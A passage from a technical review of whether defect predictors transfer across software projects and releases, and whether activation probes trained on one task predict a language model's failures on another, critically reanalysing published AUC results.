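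The first version of their ranking contained an error. Yuming Zhou, who led the study of module size, noticed that one method had a higher AUC than another on all three projects of the ReLink collection but was ranked lower. In *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) explained that they had mistaken a rescaled test statistic from a statistics package for the average ranks. On the largest collection, with 135 combinations of method and classifier, average ranks can run from 1 to 135, but the numbers they had used could only run from 0 to about 27. Neighbouring methods were therefore about 0.2 apart instead of 1. Because a gap had to exceed 1.26 to count as significant, many real differences went undetected.

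Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling ranked first before and after the correction. But only six transfer methods ranked above the baseline that used all the outside data unchanged, and seventeen ranked below it.

The table compares the corrected results for the baseline and two well-known methods, all using naive Bayes. Each cell gives the mean AUC, followed by the mean G-measure.

| Collection | All outside data, untouched | Turhan's filter | Camargo Cruz's rescaling |
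|---|---|---|---|
| Jureczko | 0.72, 0.35 | 0.73, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.62 |
| NASA | 0.75, 0.41 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.58 |
| AEEEM | 0.72, 0.52 | 0.72, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.64 |
| NetGene | 0.63, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.60 |
| ReLink | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.59 | 0.74, 0.64 |

On the first three collections, the filter raised the G-measure considerably but barely changed the AUC, so the predictor ranked modules about as well as before but had a better threshold for flagging them. A team might get much of this benefit without a transfer method by flagging a fixed share of the highest-ranked modules, which requires no labels. On NetGene and ReLink, the filter made both measures worse. The rescaling raised the AUC by 0.05 on two collections but lowered it by the same amount on ReLink.

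TCA+ has results only for the ReLink collection, where its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the untouched data. ReLink has three projects, so this is weak evidence against TCA+, but it doesn't support using the method either.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Project Defect Prediction With Meta-Learning* (Porto, Minku and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the choice of method should depend on the project. It tested 31 methods, mostly pairings of a transfer technique with a classifier, on 47 versions of 15 open-source projects. Four methods did especially well on AUC, but each did best on different projects. The researchers then trained a meta-learner to recommend one of the four for each project, using properties of its code that require no defect labels.

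The meta-learner picked the best of the four methods more often than any fixed choice would have. Its average AUC was also the highest, but not significantly higher than the best single method's, probably because the methods perform so similarly that picking the right one gains little.

### Module size against the published methods

Zhou and colleagues pointed out that most, if not all, published methods had never been compared with a ranking by size. They applied the two size rules to the public data used in the original papers and compared the results with the figures reported there. The size rules did as well as or better than most of the published methods, including many recent ones. These rules use no data from a source project, so transfer has no practical benefit if a method only equals them. Zhou and colleagues recommended comparing every new method with the size rules.

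Their design copies results from papers, so the size rules and the competing methods may have run under different conditions. It also limits each comparison to the measures the original researchers reported, which for one method was only AUC. Ni, Xia and colleagues point out both problems in *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction*. To avoid these problems, they used the same software to rerun four leading transfer methods and both size rules on 82 projects.

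This made the size rule, ManualDown, look even better. Its AUC was 0.73 or 0.74 in every collection, while the AUCs of the four methods ranged from 0.53 to 0.70. Most of the differences in AUC were statistically significant on three of the four collections.

However, the size of this gap depends on the classifier. Ni and colleagues ran three of the four methods with decision trees. Decision trees were the best classifier for Camargo Cruz's method in the uncorrected benchmark, but naive Bayes was the best after the correction. The AUC figures in the first two columns below come from Ni and colleagues, and those in the third come from the corrected benchmark.

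| Collection | Largest module first | Rescaling with a decision tree | Rescaling with naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| NASA | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Jureczko | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ReLink | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

With naive Bayes, the transfer method matches the size rule on two collections and beats it by 0.03 or 0.04 on the others. The comparison draws on two experiments, so small differences may not mean much. Still, it suggests that Ni and colleagues' rerun made transfer look worse than it is. It also shows that the winner of a 24-method benchmark improves only slightly on sorting files by length.

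### The defence: size rules waste effort

Ni and colleagues object to the size rules mainly because of the work they create. ManualDown flags the larger half of a project's modules. In the four collections, that half contained 72% to 78% of the defective modules but 86% to 93% of the code. A team following the rule would read almost all the code and still miss about a quarter of the defective modules. Reading the same amount of code at random should find more defective modules. The rule also had higher false-positive rates, at 33% to 46%, compared with 1% to 26% for the transfer methods.

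ManualUp has the opposite problem. It starts with the smallest files, which are quick to read but numerous and mostly clean. Reading 20% of the code in this order meant opening 54% to 69% of the files. On the NASA projects, the team would open an average of 1,268 clean modules before reaching the first defective one. This takes time, and developers may stop trusting a tool that begins with so many false alarms.

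Ni and colleagues trained naive Bayes on other projects and combined its scores with module size. Their method, EASC, puts the modules that the predictor flags ahead of the rest and sorts them by score divided by number of lines. They also tested an older combination, which sorts the flagged modules from smallest to largest. The next table applies their average results for the Jureczko collection to an imaginary project with 1,000 files, 300 of them defective, and a team that reads 20% of the code.

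| Reading order | Files opened | Defective files found | Share of opened files that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files, smallest first | 680 | 81 | 12% |
| EASC | 110 | 51 | 46% |
| Flagged files, smallest first | 240 | 84 | 35% |

EASC finds fewer defective files than ManualUp, but the team opens far fewer files to find them. Sorting the flagged files by size finds more defective files than ManualUp, and the team still opens fewer files. The averages for the other three collections show the same pattern. This is the best evidence here that data from other projects can improve on using size alone.

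How much the predictor adds is less clear. It probably flags longer files more often, so sorting the flagged files by size may partly be a way of skipping the smallest files, which seldom contain bugs. A simple rule could skip those files without a source project. When EASC ranks modules without regard to effort, it multiplies the predictor's score by the number of lines, and its AUC is close to ManualDown's on most collections. EASC is therefore more a way to combine outside data with size than an alternative to size.

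The methods as originally published look worse in Herbold's cost benchmark. When he limited inspection to 20% of the code, nine transfer methods tied for first place with the rule that calls every module defective. All nine used a support vector machine that gave all or nearly all modules the same label. Herbold broke ties between modules by taking the smallest first, so these methods were in effect the same as ManualUp. The benchmark's ranking of methods by cost had almost no relation to their ranking by AUC and the other usual measures (a correlation of −0.05). Only six of the 26 methods had been evaluated on cost or effort when they were first proposed.

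Another argument for transfer is that simple rules need labels too, because someone has to know which rule to use. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) compared twelve such rules with four trained predictors on code changes from six projects. Some rules did well and others badly, and there was no way to tell which from the unlabelled data. On the F-measure, a rule significantly beat the best trained predictor in only two cases. The trained predictors learned from earlier changes in the same project, however, so the results support using local labels more than they support transfer. The argument is also weaker against a size rule chosen in advance, since Ni and colleagues found that ranking the largest modules first gave nearly the same average AUC in all four collections.

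### Mismatched metrics against the same rules

Heterogeneous methods have a harder task and did worse. Chen and colleagues compared five of them, including Nam and colleagues' metric matching, with simple rules on 34 target projects. Each heterogeneous method learned from one source project at a time.

On AUC, metric matching was significantly better than ManualDown on 5 target projects and significantly worse on 22. Each of the other four heterogeneous methods was significantly better than ManualDown on at most 3 projects and significantly worse on at least 28. These counts cover only the 623 pairs in which metric matching found a match, so they exclude cases where it could make no prediction. CLAMI was the closest competitor to metric matching, which was significantly better on 4 projects, significantly worse on 11 and tied on 19.

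When only 20% of the code was inspected, ManualUp found significantly more of the defective modules than each heterogeneous method on at least 25 of the 34 projects. The simple rules that use all the metrics did much worse on measures of effort, and usually lost to the heterogeneous methods on a measure that compares the whole reading order with the best possible one. The evidence for simple rules therefore mostly supports rules based on module size.

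Even size is probably not the best simple rule. For each target, Chen and colleagues also looked for the single metric with the highest AUC, and it was the number of lines in only 4 of 34 projects. Finding that metric requires the target's defect labels, though, so its AUC is a goal for other methods rather than a fair comparison.

Chen and colleagues conclude that heterogeneous methods and simple rules are complementary to some extent, because they tend to identify different defective modules. McNemar's test, which they used, doesn't establish this. It compares the number of defective modules that only the first method catches with the number that only the second catches. If those numbers are one and eight, the difference is statistically significant, but mainly because the second method catches more. If both numbers are 50, the test shows no difference even though the methods are highly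 complementary.

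## Does a defect predictor survive the next release of the same project?

A project that has already shipped a release can train a defect predictor on its own repair records and apply it to the next release, without needing methods for borrowing data from other projects. This is called cross-version prediction. It looks like the easiest kind of transfer because the two releases share their metrics, most of their code and usually many of their developers.

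Releases of the same project can still differ in ways that affect a predictor. Developers leave, and newcomers bring different habits. A rewrite may remove the cause of one kind of bug and introduce another. The share of defective modules can also change sharply. In *A Dynamic Model Selection Approach to Mitigate the Change of Balance Problem*, Demanou, Monden and Tsunoda (2022) trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on one release of each of ten projects and tested it on a later one. In Log4j, a logging library, the defective share rose from 34% to 92%. The predictor flagged 57 modules, 54 of them correctly, but missed 135 defective ones. In the text editor jEdit, the share fell from 13% to 2%, and only 5 of the 38 modules flagged were defective.

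Labels also arrive late. A team can label a change as defective once someone traces a bug to it, but can label it clean only after enough time has passed without anyone finding a bug. When a new release comes out, many bugs in the previous one may still be undiscovered. The most recent training code, which probably resembles the new release most, therefore has the least reliable labels.

### Good periods and bad ones

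In *Time variance and defect prediction in software projects* (2011), Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues tracked prediction quality month by month in Eclipse, Mozilla, Netbeans and Open Office, each with over six years of history. They trained decision trees on past revisions and bug reports to predict which files would have a bug reported in a given month.

Prediction quality varied a lot. In Eclipse, predictors trained on different stretches of history had an average AUC of about 0.9 for April 2005 but only about 0.6 for August 2003.

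The researchers tested how long a predictor stayed useful by training on two-month windows of data from further and further in the past. They counted a period as stable if more than 80% of the results within it had an AUC above 0.65. This is a low threshold, taken from the best result that an older method, BugCache, achieved on Eclipse with its smallest setting. Eclipse had one stable period from April 2002 to July 2003, and a less pronounced one from March to October 2004. Mozilla had one from May 2001 to November 2004, long enough for a predictor more than three years old to reach an AUC of about 0.7. Predictors trained on data from further back tended to fall to nearly 0.5.

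Changes in the team explain some of the variation. In Eclipse, having ten more authors than in the training period was associated with a 0.065 drop in AUC. This fits concept drift, since a file with the same history could carry a different risk once other people edit it. But the effect was about a tenth as large in the other three projects, and not significant in Open Office. The number of authors is also a poor warning sign. In Eclipse it dipped just before the predictions got worse in July 2003, but it had also dipped in January and April, when the predictions were still good.

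### Predictors that score single changes

Just-in-time predictors score each code change as a developer submits it. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, tested them on 37,524 changes to the application toolkit Qt and the cloud computing platform OpenStack. They divided each project's history into periods of three or six months, trained a form of logistic regression on each period, and tested it on the later ones.

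McIntosh and Kamei found that a model's AUC and calibration both dropped considerably within a year of training. Feature importance also shifted. The size of a change was usually the strongest predictor, but a model trained in one period could over- or underestimate how much size, or the code review record, would matter later. They recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

Part of this instability came from bad labels. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, checked 1,880 of the OpenStack issues by hand. They found that 29% were not bugs, and another 11% had causes outside the project's code history, such as a changed requirement or a fault in an external library. For those 11%, the usual labelling algorithm wrongly marks the last edit to the repaired lines as the cause. After the researchers removed these false links, predictors trained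 on a single period lost 0.08 to 0.19 of AUC after a year, compared with 0.03 to 0.34 with the original labels.

Even the smaller losses may exaggerate how much a team gains by retraining, because they are measured from a predictor's score on its own training data, where it usually does best. As with other kinds of transfer, it is more useful to compare the old predictor with a newly trained one on the same cases. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues report enough figures for this comparison, and the table below uses their results for three-month periods.

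| Period under test | Year-old predictor, on its own training period | Year-old predictor, on the period under test | Predictor from the previous period, on the period under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In the last three periods, the fresh predictor was only 0.02 better than the year-old one. In the first two, it was 0.06 and 0.11 better. Those two old predictors came from the first six months of the data, when there may have been less data to learn from or the project may have been changing faster.

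Other projects show even less ageing. Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, repeated the experiment on Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of Eclipse, using six-month periods. They concluded that predictive power did not change with time, whether they used random forests or logistic regression. That may be slightly too strong, since one of their Eclipse examples shows a small loss: on the seventh period, a predictor trained on the second had an AUC of 0.69, while one trained two years later, on the sixth, had 0.73.

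In these four projects, training on all past data also gave a slightly higher AUC than training on the latest period alone, by 0.01 to 0.02. In Qt and OpenStack, recent data worked better. Jahanshahi and colleagues note that their projects were evolving less rapidly than those two, which may explain the difference. However, the importance of the features kept shifting in all of these projects. A predictor can therefore keep its AUC while its feature importances go out of date, which matters if managers use them to judge what makes a change risky and decide what to improve.

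### Detecting drift between versions

Teams want to know when their defect predictor has become outdated. Kabir, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Version Software Defect Prediction Considering Concept Drift and Chronological Splitting*, built a three-stage drift detector and tested it on 30 versions of seven projects.

1. Put the versions in date order and choose an older window to compare with the recent version. The window can be the one version before it, the two before it, or all earlier ones.
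2. Count a predictor's correct and wrong predictions in each window, and test whether its error rate has changed. If the result reaches one threshold, raise a warning but keep the current predictor. If it reaches the other, raise the drift flag. If it reaches neither, raise the "control" flag, which means that conditions look stable.
3. Use the flags to decide when to update the predictor.

The detector flagged drift at the same 16 of the 23 steps from one version to the next with all three windows, so the choice of window would not have changed what a team did. Kabir and colleagues nonetheless concluded that a short moving window detects drift better than the full history does, and the signal was sometimes much stronger with a short window. At one step, the test statistic was 89.9 with a single older version and 4.0 with all of them.

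A flag also doesn't establish concept drift, because the error rate depends on the share of modules that are defective. In one project, prop-1, that share went from 8% to 36% and then back to 6% in successive versions, and those two changes produced the strongest signals of all. Suppose a predictor catches 20% of defective modules and wrongly labels 2% of clean ones defective, both before and after such a jump. Its error rate goes from 9% to 30%, though it is as good at telling defective modules from clean ones as before.

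Two of the 16 flags are doubtful for another reason. They come from JM, a NASA data set whose versions 1 and 1.3 have the same number of modules (7,782) and of defective modules (1,672). The two versions are probably the same data, in which case the detector found drift from version 1 to 1.2 and then back to the original data in 1.3.

The method also requires knowing which predictions were wrong, so it can't give a warning until the bugs in the new version have been found. By then, the team has already relied on the predictor for some time.

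### Training on the future

Researchers often test predictors by cross-validation. They divide the data at random into several parts, then test a predictor on each part after training it on the others. Because the split ignores dates, a predictor can be trained on data from 2010 and tested on bugs from 2009. If a new kind of bug appeared in between, the training data can include examples of it that were not available in 2009.

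A test that ignores dates often trains a predictor on later releases and tests it on earlier ones. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three releases, from 2008, 2009 and 2010. Three of the six ways to train on one release and test on another go backwards in time. Training on two releases and testing on the third goes at least partly backwards in two cases out of three. Some researchers who kept the releases of one project in order still ignored dates when they trained on one project and tested on another.

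Bangash and colleagues re-evaluated five cross-project methods on the Jureczko collection, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. The methods' performance varied with the time period, whether measured by AUC, the F-measure or the correlation between predicted and actual labels. A conclusion from one period may therefore not hold in the next, so they advise researchers to state the period a result covers.

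Labels can leak information from the future even when the code is in date order. Suppose a developer submits a change in June and a user reports the resulting bug in September. A data set compiled years later will label the June change as defective, so a researcher who uses it to simulate a predictor trained in July will train that predictor on information nobody had in July. Bangash and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving a gap between the training and test periods, ideally as long as it takes for people to report and fix a bug. A predictor in use has no such gap, because its team wants to score changes on the day they are submitted. For that situation, Song and Minku propose tracking a predictor's performance throughout development, so that a company knows when to stop trusting it, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*.

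### Copying the last label

Successive releases are also very similar, and ordering them by date doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a new release has 1,000 files. Developers didn't edit 900 of them, and those keep their old labels, 810 clean and 90 defective. Among the 100 edited files, 60 stay clean, 10 stay defective, 10 become defective and 20 become clean.

One way to predict bugs in a new release is to copy each file's label from the last one. The table shows how many files are labeled correctly by this rule, which ignores the edits, and by an invented predictor that looks at them.

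| What happened to the file | Files | Copying the last label | Predictor that looks at edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed clean | 870 | 870 | 830 |
| Stayed defective | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Became defective | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Became clean | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| All files | 1,000 | 970 | 940 |

The copying rule, which gives each file the status it had in the previous release, is right 97% of the time and has an F-measure of 0.87. The other predictor is right 94% of the time and has an F-measure of 0.77. The copying rule scores higher on these usual measures, but it is wrong about every file whose status changed and gives the team no information beyond what was in the old bug reports.

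Real releases are close to this example. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) compared the copying rule with trained predictors on six open-source Java projects. Its version of the rule treats newly added files as clean. In the table, the F-measure is an average over the defective and clean classes, and the third column counts only the edited files whose status changed.

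| Project | Files also in the previous release | Files that changed status | Copying rule: F-measure, AUC | Random forest: F-measure, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 98% | 7% | 0.73, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.89 |
| Groovy | 84% | 1% | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.81 |
| Derby | 79% | 8% | 0.69, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.87 |
| Camel | 89% | 2% | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.80 |
| HBase | 84% | 11% | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.71 |
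| JRuby | 85% | 10% | 0.56, 0.73 | 0.54, 0.85 |

On the F-measure, the random forest never beats the copying rule. Hesamolhokama and colleagues conclude that the reported accuracy of traditional predictors is largely an illusion. The AUC figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because the random forest scores higher on all six projects, by 0.07 to 0.23. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the copying rule, which can only sort files into two groups and so leaves most of them tied. Still, the random forest's ranking contains information that a file's last label does not, possibly something as simple as the file's length.

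The same problem arises more generally when the training data contains near-copies of the test cases. In *Cross-Version Defect Prediction*, Oneț-Marian and Hotea (2025) tested three kinds of predictor, each combining many decision trees, on 28 pairs of successive versions. They found that identical or very similar cases in the two versions inflated the measured performance.

Whether a predictor can score well just by repeating old labels depends on how the label is defined. Ekanayake and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on Eclipse, predicting a bug report in a given month for every file that had one during the two training months. Its AUC was mostly close to 0.5. Only about one file in twenty had a bug report in a single month, and which ones did probably depended partly on chance. A label that covers a whole release is more likely to stay the same. Similarly, a frozen probe can score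 well on an updated language model by predicting the old model's failures, if the new model still fails on mostly the same questions.

### Scoring the files that changed

A fair test uses only code and bug reports that existed before the tested release for training. It also reports separate scores for files whose status changed, with the copying rule as a baseline. Hesamolhokama and colleagues did this for the files that developers edited between Lucene 2.9 and 3.0. Besides the random forest, they tested a system in which four language models from 2025 debate whether an edit has introduced or removed a bug. The percentages show how often each method was right.

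| What happened to the edited file | Files | Copying the last label | Random forest | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed clean | 860 | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Stayed defective | 45 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Became defective | 25 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Became clean | 65 | 0% | 4% | 18% |

The random forest missed every newly defective file. Its figures exclude lucky hits, where a predictor was wrong about a file in the old release, repeated its answer, and was right only because the file's status had changed. Lucky hits can account for a whole score, as they did for a simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, which was right about 53 of the files that changed status. It gave every file in this group the same answer in both releases, so it had been wrong about all 53 in the old one.

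The debate system found about half of the newly defective files but also raised many false alarms. At the rates in the table, it would catch 13 of the 25 and wrongly flag about 250 files that stayed clean. Stronger models may do better.

Separate scores also show how little data there is on newly defective files, the cases that matter most. Lucene had 25 among more than 1,300 files, and Groovy had about 10. With so few, researchers can't reliably tell from a single pair of releases which of two predictors is better at finding new bugs, so they would have to pool results from many pairs.

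## Does a probe trained on one task predict a language model's failures on another?

When only the task changes, the model's activations keep their meaning, so nobody has to match features between source and target. But those features may relate to failure differently on the new task.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) tested whether probes transferred between ten datasets and found that they did so mainly when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes seldom beat a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

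Poor transfer could have three causes. The model may have separate failure signals for different tasks, in which case better training on one task won't help with another. The tasks may share a signal that the probe misses because a shortcut, such as answer length, predicts errors just as well in the training data. Or the probe, with thousands of weights and few examples, may have overfitted to chance patterns in its training set.

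### From trivia to other facts, and to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained trivia probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. The table shows the range of AUCs across the six models.

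| Test questions | AUC of the trivia probe |
|---|---|
| Other trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) | 0.50–0.60 |

They suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be distinct directions in the model. But the probe did as well on simple sums as on trivia, so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. Word problems take several steps, and the trivia probe may miss whatever makes a model go wrong in a long solution.

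Probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted failures there reasonably well, so the poor transfer cannot be explained by those failures being unpredictable. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because it should shrink as the training set grows. Training on 2,560 trivia questions was enough to match a probe trained on 48,540, but the AUC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used.

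Probes transfer better within mathematics. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought containing several intermediate answers. Its probes predict whether each intermediate answer is correct after the model has written it, so they use more information than the question alone. The table gives AUCs for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. MATH and AIME contain competition problems, with AIME's being harder, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

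| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset (native) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |

The GSM8K probe scores 0.56 on the logic puzzles, where the native probe reaches only 0.67. Probes transferred between logic and mathematics, in either direction, score at most 0.11 lower than native probes, and the logic probe does as well on AIME as AIME's own. These results are weak evidence for separate signals. However, the transferred probes' scores are misleading as probabilities. On AIME, their calibration errors were 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the native probe.

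Losses can be larger on other tasks. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) studies errors that models make when calling software tools. It reports AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 within one dataset, but performance across domains peaks at about 70–75%.

### How a probe can do worse than guessing

Some transferred probes rank cases backwards. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, where each case combines a question, a passage and an answer. The transferred probes had AUCs from 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The researchers supplied the answers in both datasets, so the labels show whether those answers were correct, not whether the model made a mistake of its own.

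This example shows how an AUC can fall below 0.5. A model has only two activations, x and y, and there are two tasks with four cases each.

| | Failures (x, y) | Successes (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Source task | (3, 0) and (3, 2) | (1, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Target task | (0, 3) and (2, 3) | (1, 1) and (3, 1) |

On the source task, x separates the failures perfectly, so the probe learns the weights (1, 0) and its score is x. On the target task, the probe gives the failures scores of 0 and 2 and the successes scores of 1 and 3. The failure scores higher in only one of the four failure-success pairs (2 against 1), so the AUC is 0.25. A native probe would learn the weights (0, 1), so its score would be y and its AUC would be 1.0.

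The two weight vectors are at right angles, but the old probe does worse than guessing because failures on the target task tend to have lower values of x. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were also almost at right angles (cosine 0.08).

Reversing the sign of the score in the example would raise the AUC to 0.75. Orgad and colleagues in effect allowed for this by reporting the higher of the AUC and one minus the AUC. That is reasonable for testing whether the activations contain any information, and it would turn HaluEval's 0.18 into 0.82. But a team using the probe on a new task can't tell which sign is right until it has some labelled failures.

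The angle between two probes is a poor guide to how well one will replace the other. It would be a good guide if failures and successes formed round, bell-shaped clouds of the same size. In that case, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and θ for the angle,

transferred AUC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(native AUC))

A cosine of ±0.08 and a native AUC of 0.99 would then give a transferred AUC between 0.43 and 0.57, far from 0.18.

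The formula can also underestimate transfer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome when a model verifies its own answers. A probe trained on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUC of 0.93 on trivia, close to the 0.99 of the probe trained on trivia. The cosine between the two probes was only 0.13, for which the formula gives an AUC of 0.61. The trivia probe had an AUC of 0.59 on MNLI, while the MNLI probe had 0.87.

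Noise can also make two probes look unrelated. If two probes estimate the same true direction, but each estimate includes independent noise three times as long as the signal, their cosine will be about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on few examples could easily be that noisy. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal directions for factual, domain-specific and calibration tasks. Before treating these angles as evidence of separate signals, one would want to know the angle between two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset.

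Probes trained on behaviour labels can also do worse than chance on a new dataset. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, to predict from a model's reasoning whether its response would be harmful. When tested on another safety dataset, Aegis, the probes had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.88 for five models, but 0.31 and 0.46 for two Gemma-4 models, where chance is 0.5.

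They then trained a second classifier on how the probe's score changes over the prompt and the reasoning, again using only WildGuardMix. This raised the two Gemma AUCs to 0.80 and 0.84. The probe's scores therefore still contained useful information about harmful responses on Aegis, and the earlier, lower AUCs came from reducing those scores to a single number.

### Training on several datasets

If a feature correlates with failure in one dataset and with success in another, a probe trained on both will give it less weight. To test this, Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out. The table shows average AUCs on the question sets SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

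| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

These gains are hard to explain if every dataset has its own signal, because the probe was never trained on the dataset it was tested on. The GPT-2 models gained little, possibly because they are the smallest models here or because they are the only ones without instruction tuning. The averages leave out HaluEval, where transfer had failed worst.

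Pooling training datasets also helps probes predict a model's own errors. On average, the medical probes of Jafar and colleagues had an AUC of 0.624 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.558 on the other eight. Training on eight datasets and testing on the ninth gave 0.627, about the same as the native average of 0.637. The researchers repeated the experiment on five reading-comprehension datasets, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. The average AUC of probes trained on one dataset fell from 0.759 on that dataset to 0.709 on the others, and pooling raised it to 0.763.

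Training on a single varied dataset may also help a probe transfer. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on narrow datasets such as cities or medals transferred unevenly, while those trained on trivia, which covers many topics, transferred best overall.

Jafar and colleagues also tried two ways of adapting a pooled medical probe to its target. The first, CORAL, is similar to the transfer component analysis that Nam, Pan and Kim used on software. It transforms the source activations so that their variances and correlations match those from about 100 unlabelled target questions. CORAL raised one probe's average AUC from 0.657 to 0.691, but about nine-tenths of that gain came from a single dataset with only eight wrong answers in its test set. On reading comprehension, it slightly lowered the AUC.

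The second was to add a few labelled target questions to the training data. Adding ten or fewer made the probe slightly worse, and adding fifty raised its AUC only from 0.619 to 0.641.

### Overfitting, shortcuts or separate signals?

Jafar and colleagues tested for overfitting by keeping only a random 250 of the 2,560 activations. The AUC on unseen datasets rose from 0.627 to 0.678 for medicine and from 0.763 to 0.788 for reading comprehension. A random choice can't favour a failure signal over a shortcut, so the improvement probably came from having fewer weights to fit. Stopping training early while keeping all 2,560 activations gave similar gains.

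Choosing the 250 medical activations that separated errors most consistently across the sources gave an AUC of 0.689, which is not reliably better than choosing at random. Only 10.7% of those activations had the same sign in all eight sources. Ranking activations by a measure that took the sign into account raised that share to 58%, but the AUC was 0.677, the same as for random choices. Reversed signs in individual activations therefore don't seem to be the main reason these probes transferred poorly.

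Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for shortcuts in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was right. In the training data, each word followed equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so answer length alone could not predict the label.

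They compared the balanced probe with an ordinary probe that reads the end of the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Both were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. Each table cell gives the ordinary probe's AUC, then the balanced probe's.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
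| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on the training dataset, TriviaQA, and the balanced probe did better on other datasets, as one would expect if shortcuts were the problem. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its balanced probe did much better even on TriviaQA.

Balancing the labels doesn't completely remove shortcuts. If short answers are usually correct, a neural network can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may use a similar shortcut. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

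Their neural networks beat linear probes in five of the six transfer tests, but this doesn't establish that correctness itself is encoded non-linearly. Whether the added word is right depends on how the word and the answer combine, which a linear probe can't capture from separate signals for each.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models have a transferable correctness signal. Their results support this for factual questions, the only kind in their three datasets. They left out HaluEval's passages and used the models' own answers, which may partly explain why their probes worked on HaluEval while Cho and colleagues' probes ranked cases backwards.

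Tasks that differ more may still have separate failure signals. Jafar and colleagues' pooled medical probes had an average AUC of 0.500 on reading comprehension, and the reading probes averaged 0.489 on medicine. Using fewer activations had reduced overfitting within each task, but it did not improve transfer between them. The tasks differed in topic, grading rule and whether they included a passage, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. AUCs on individual datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.74, although the highest came from a dataset with only eight errors.

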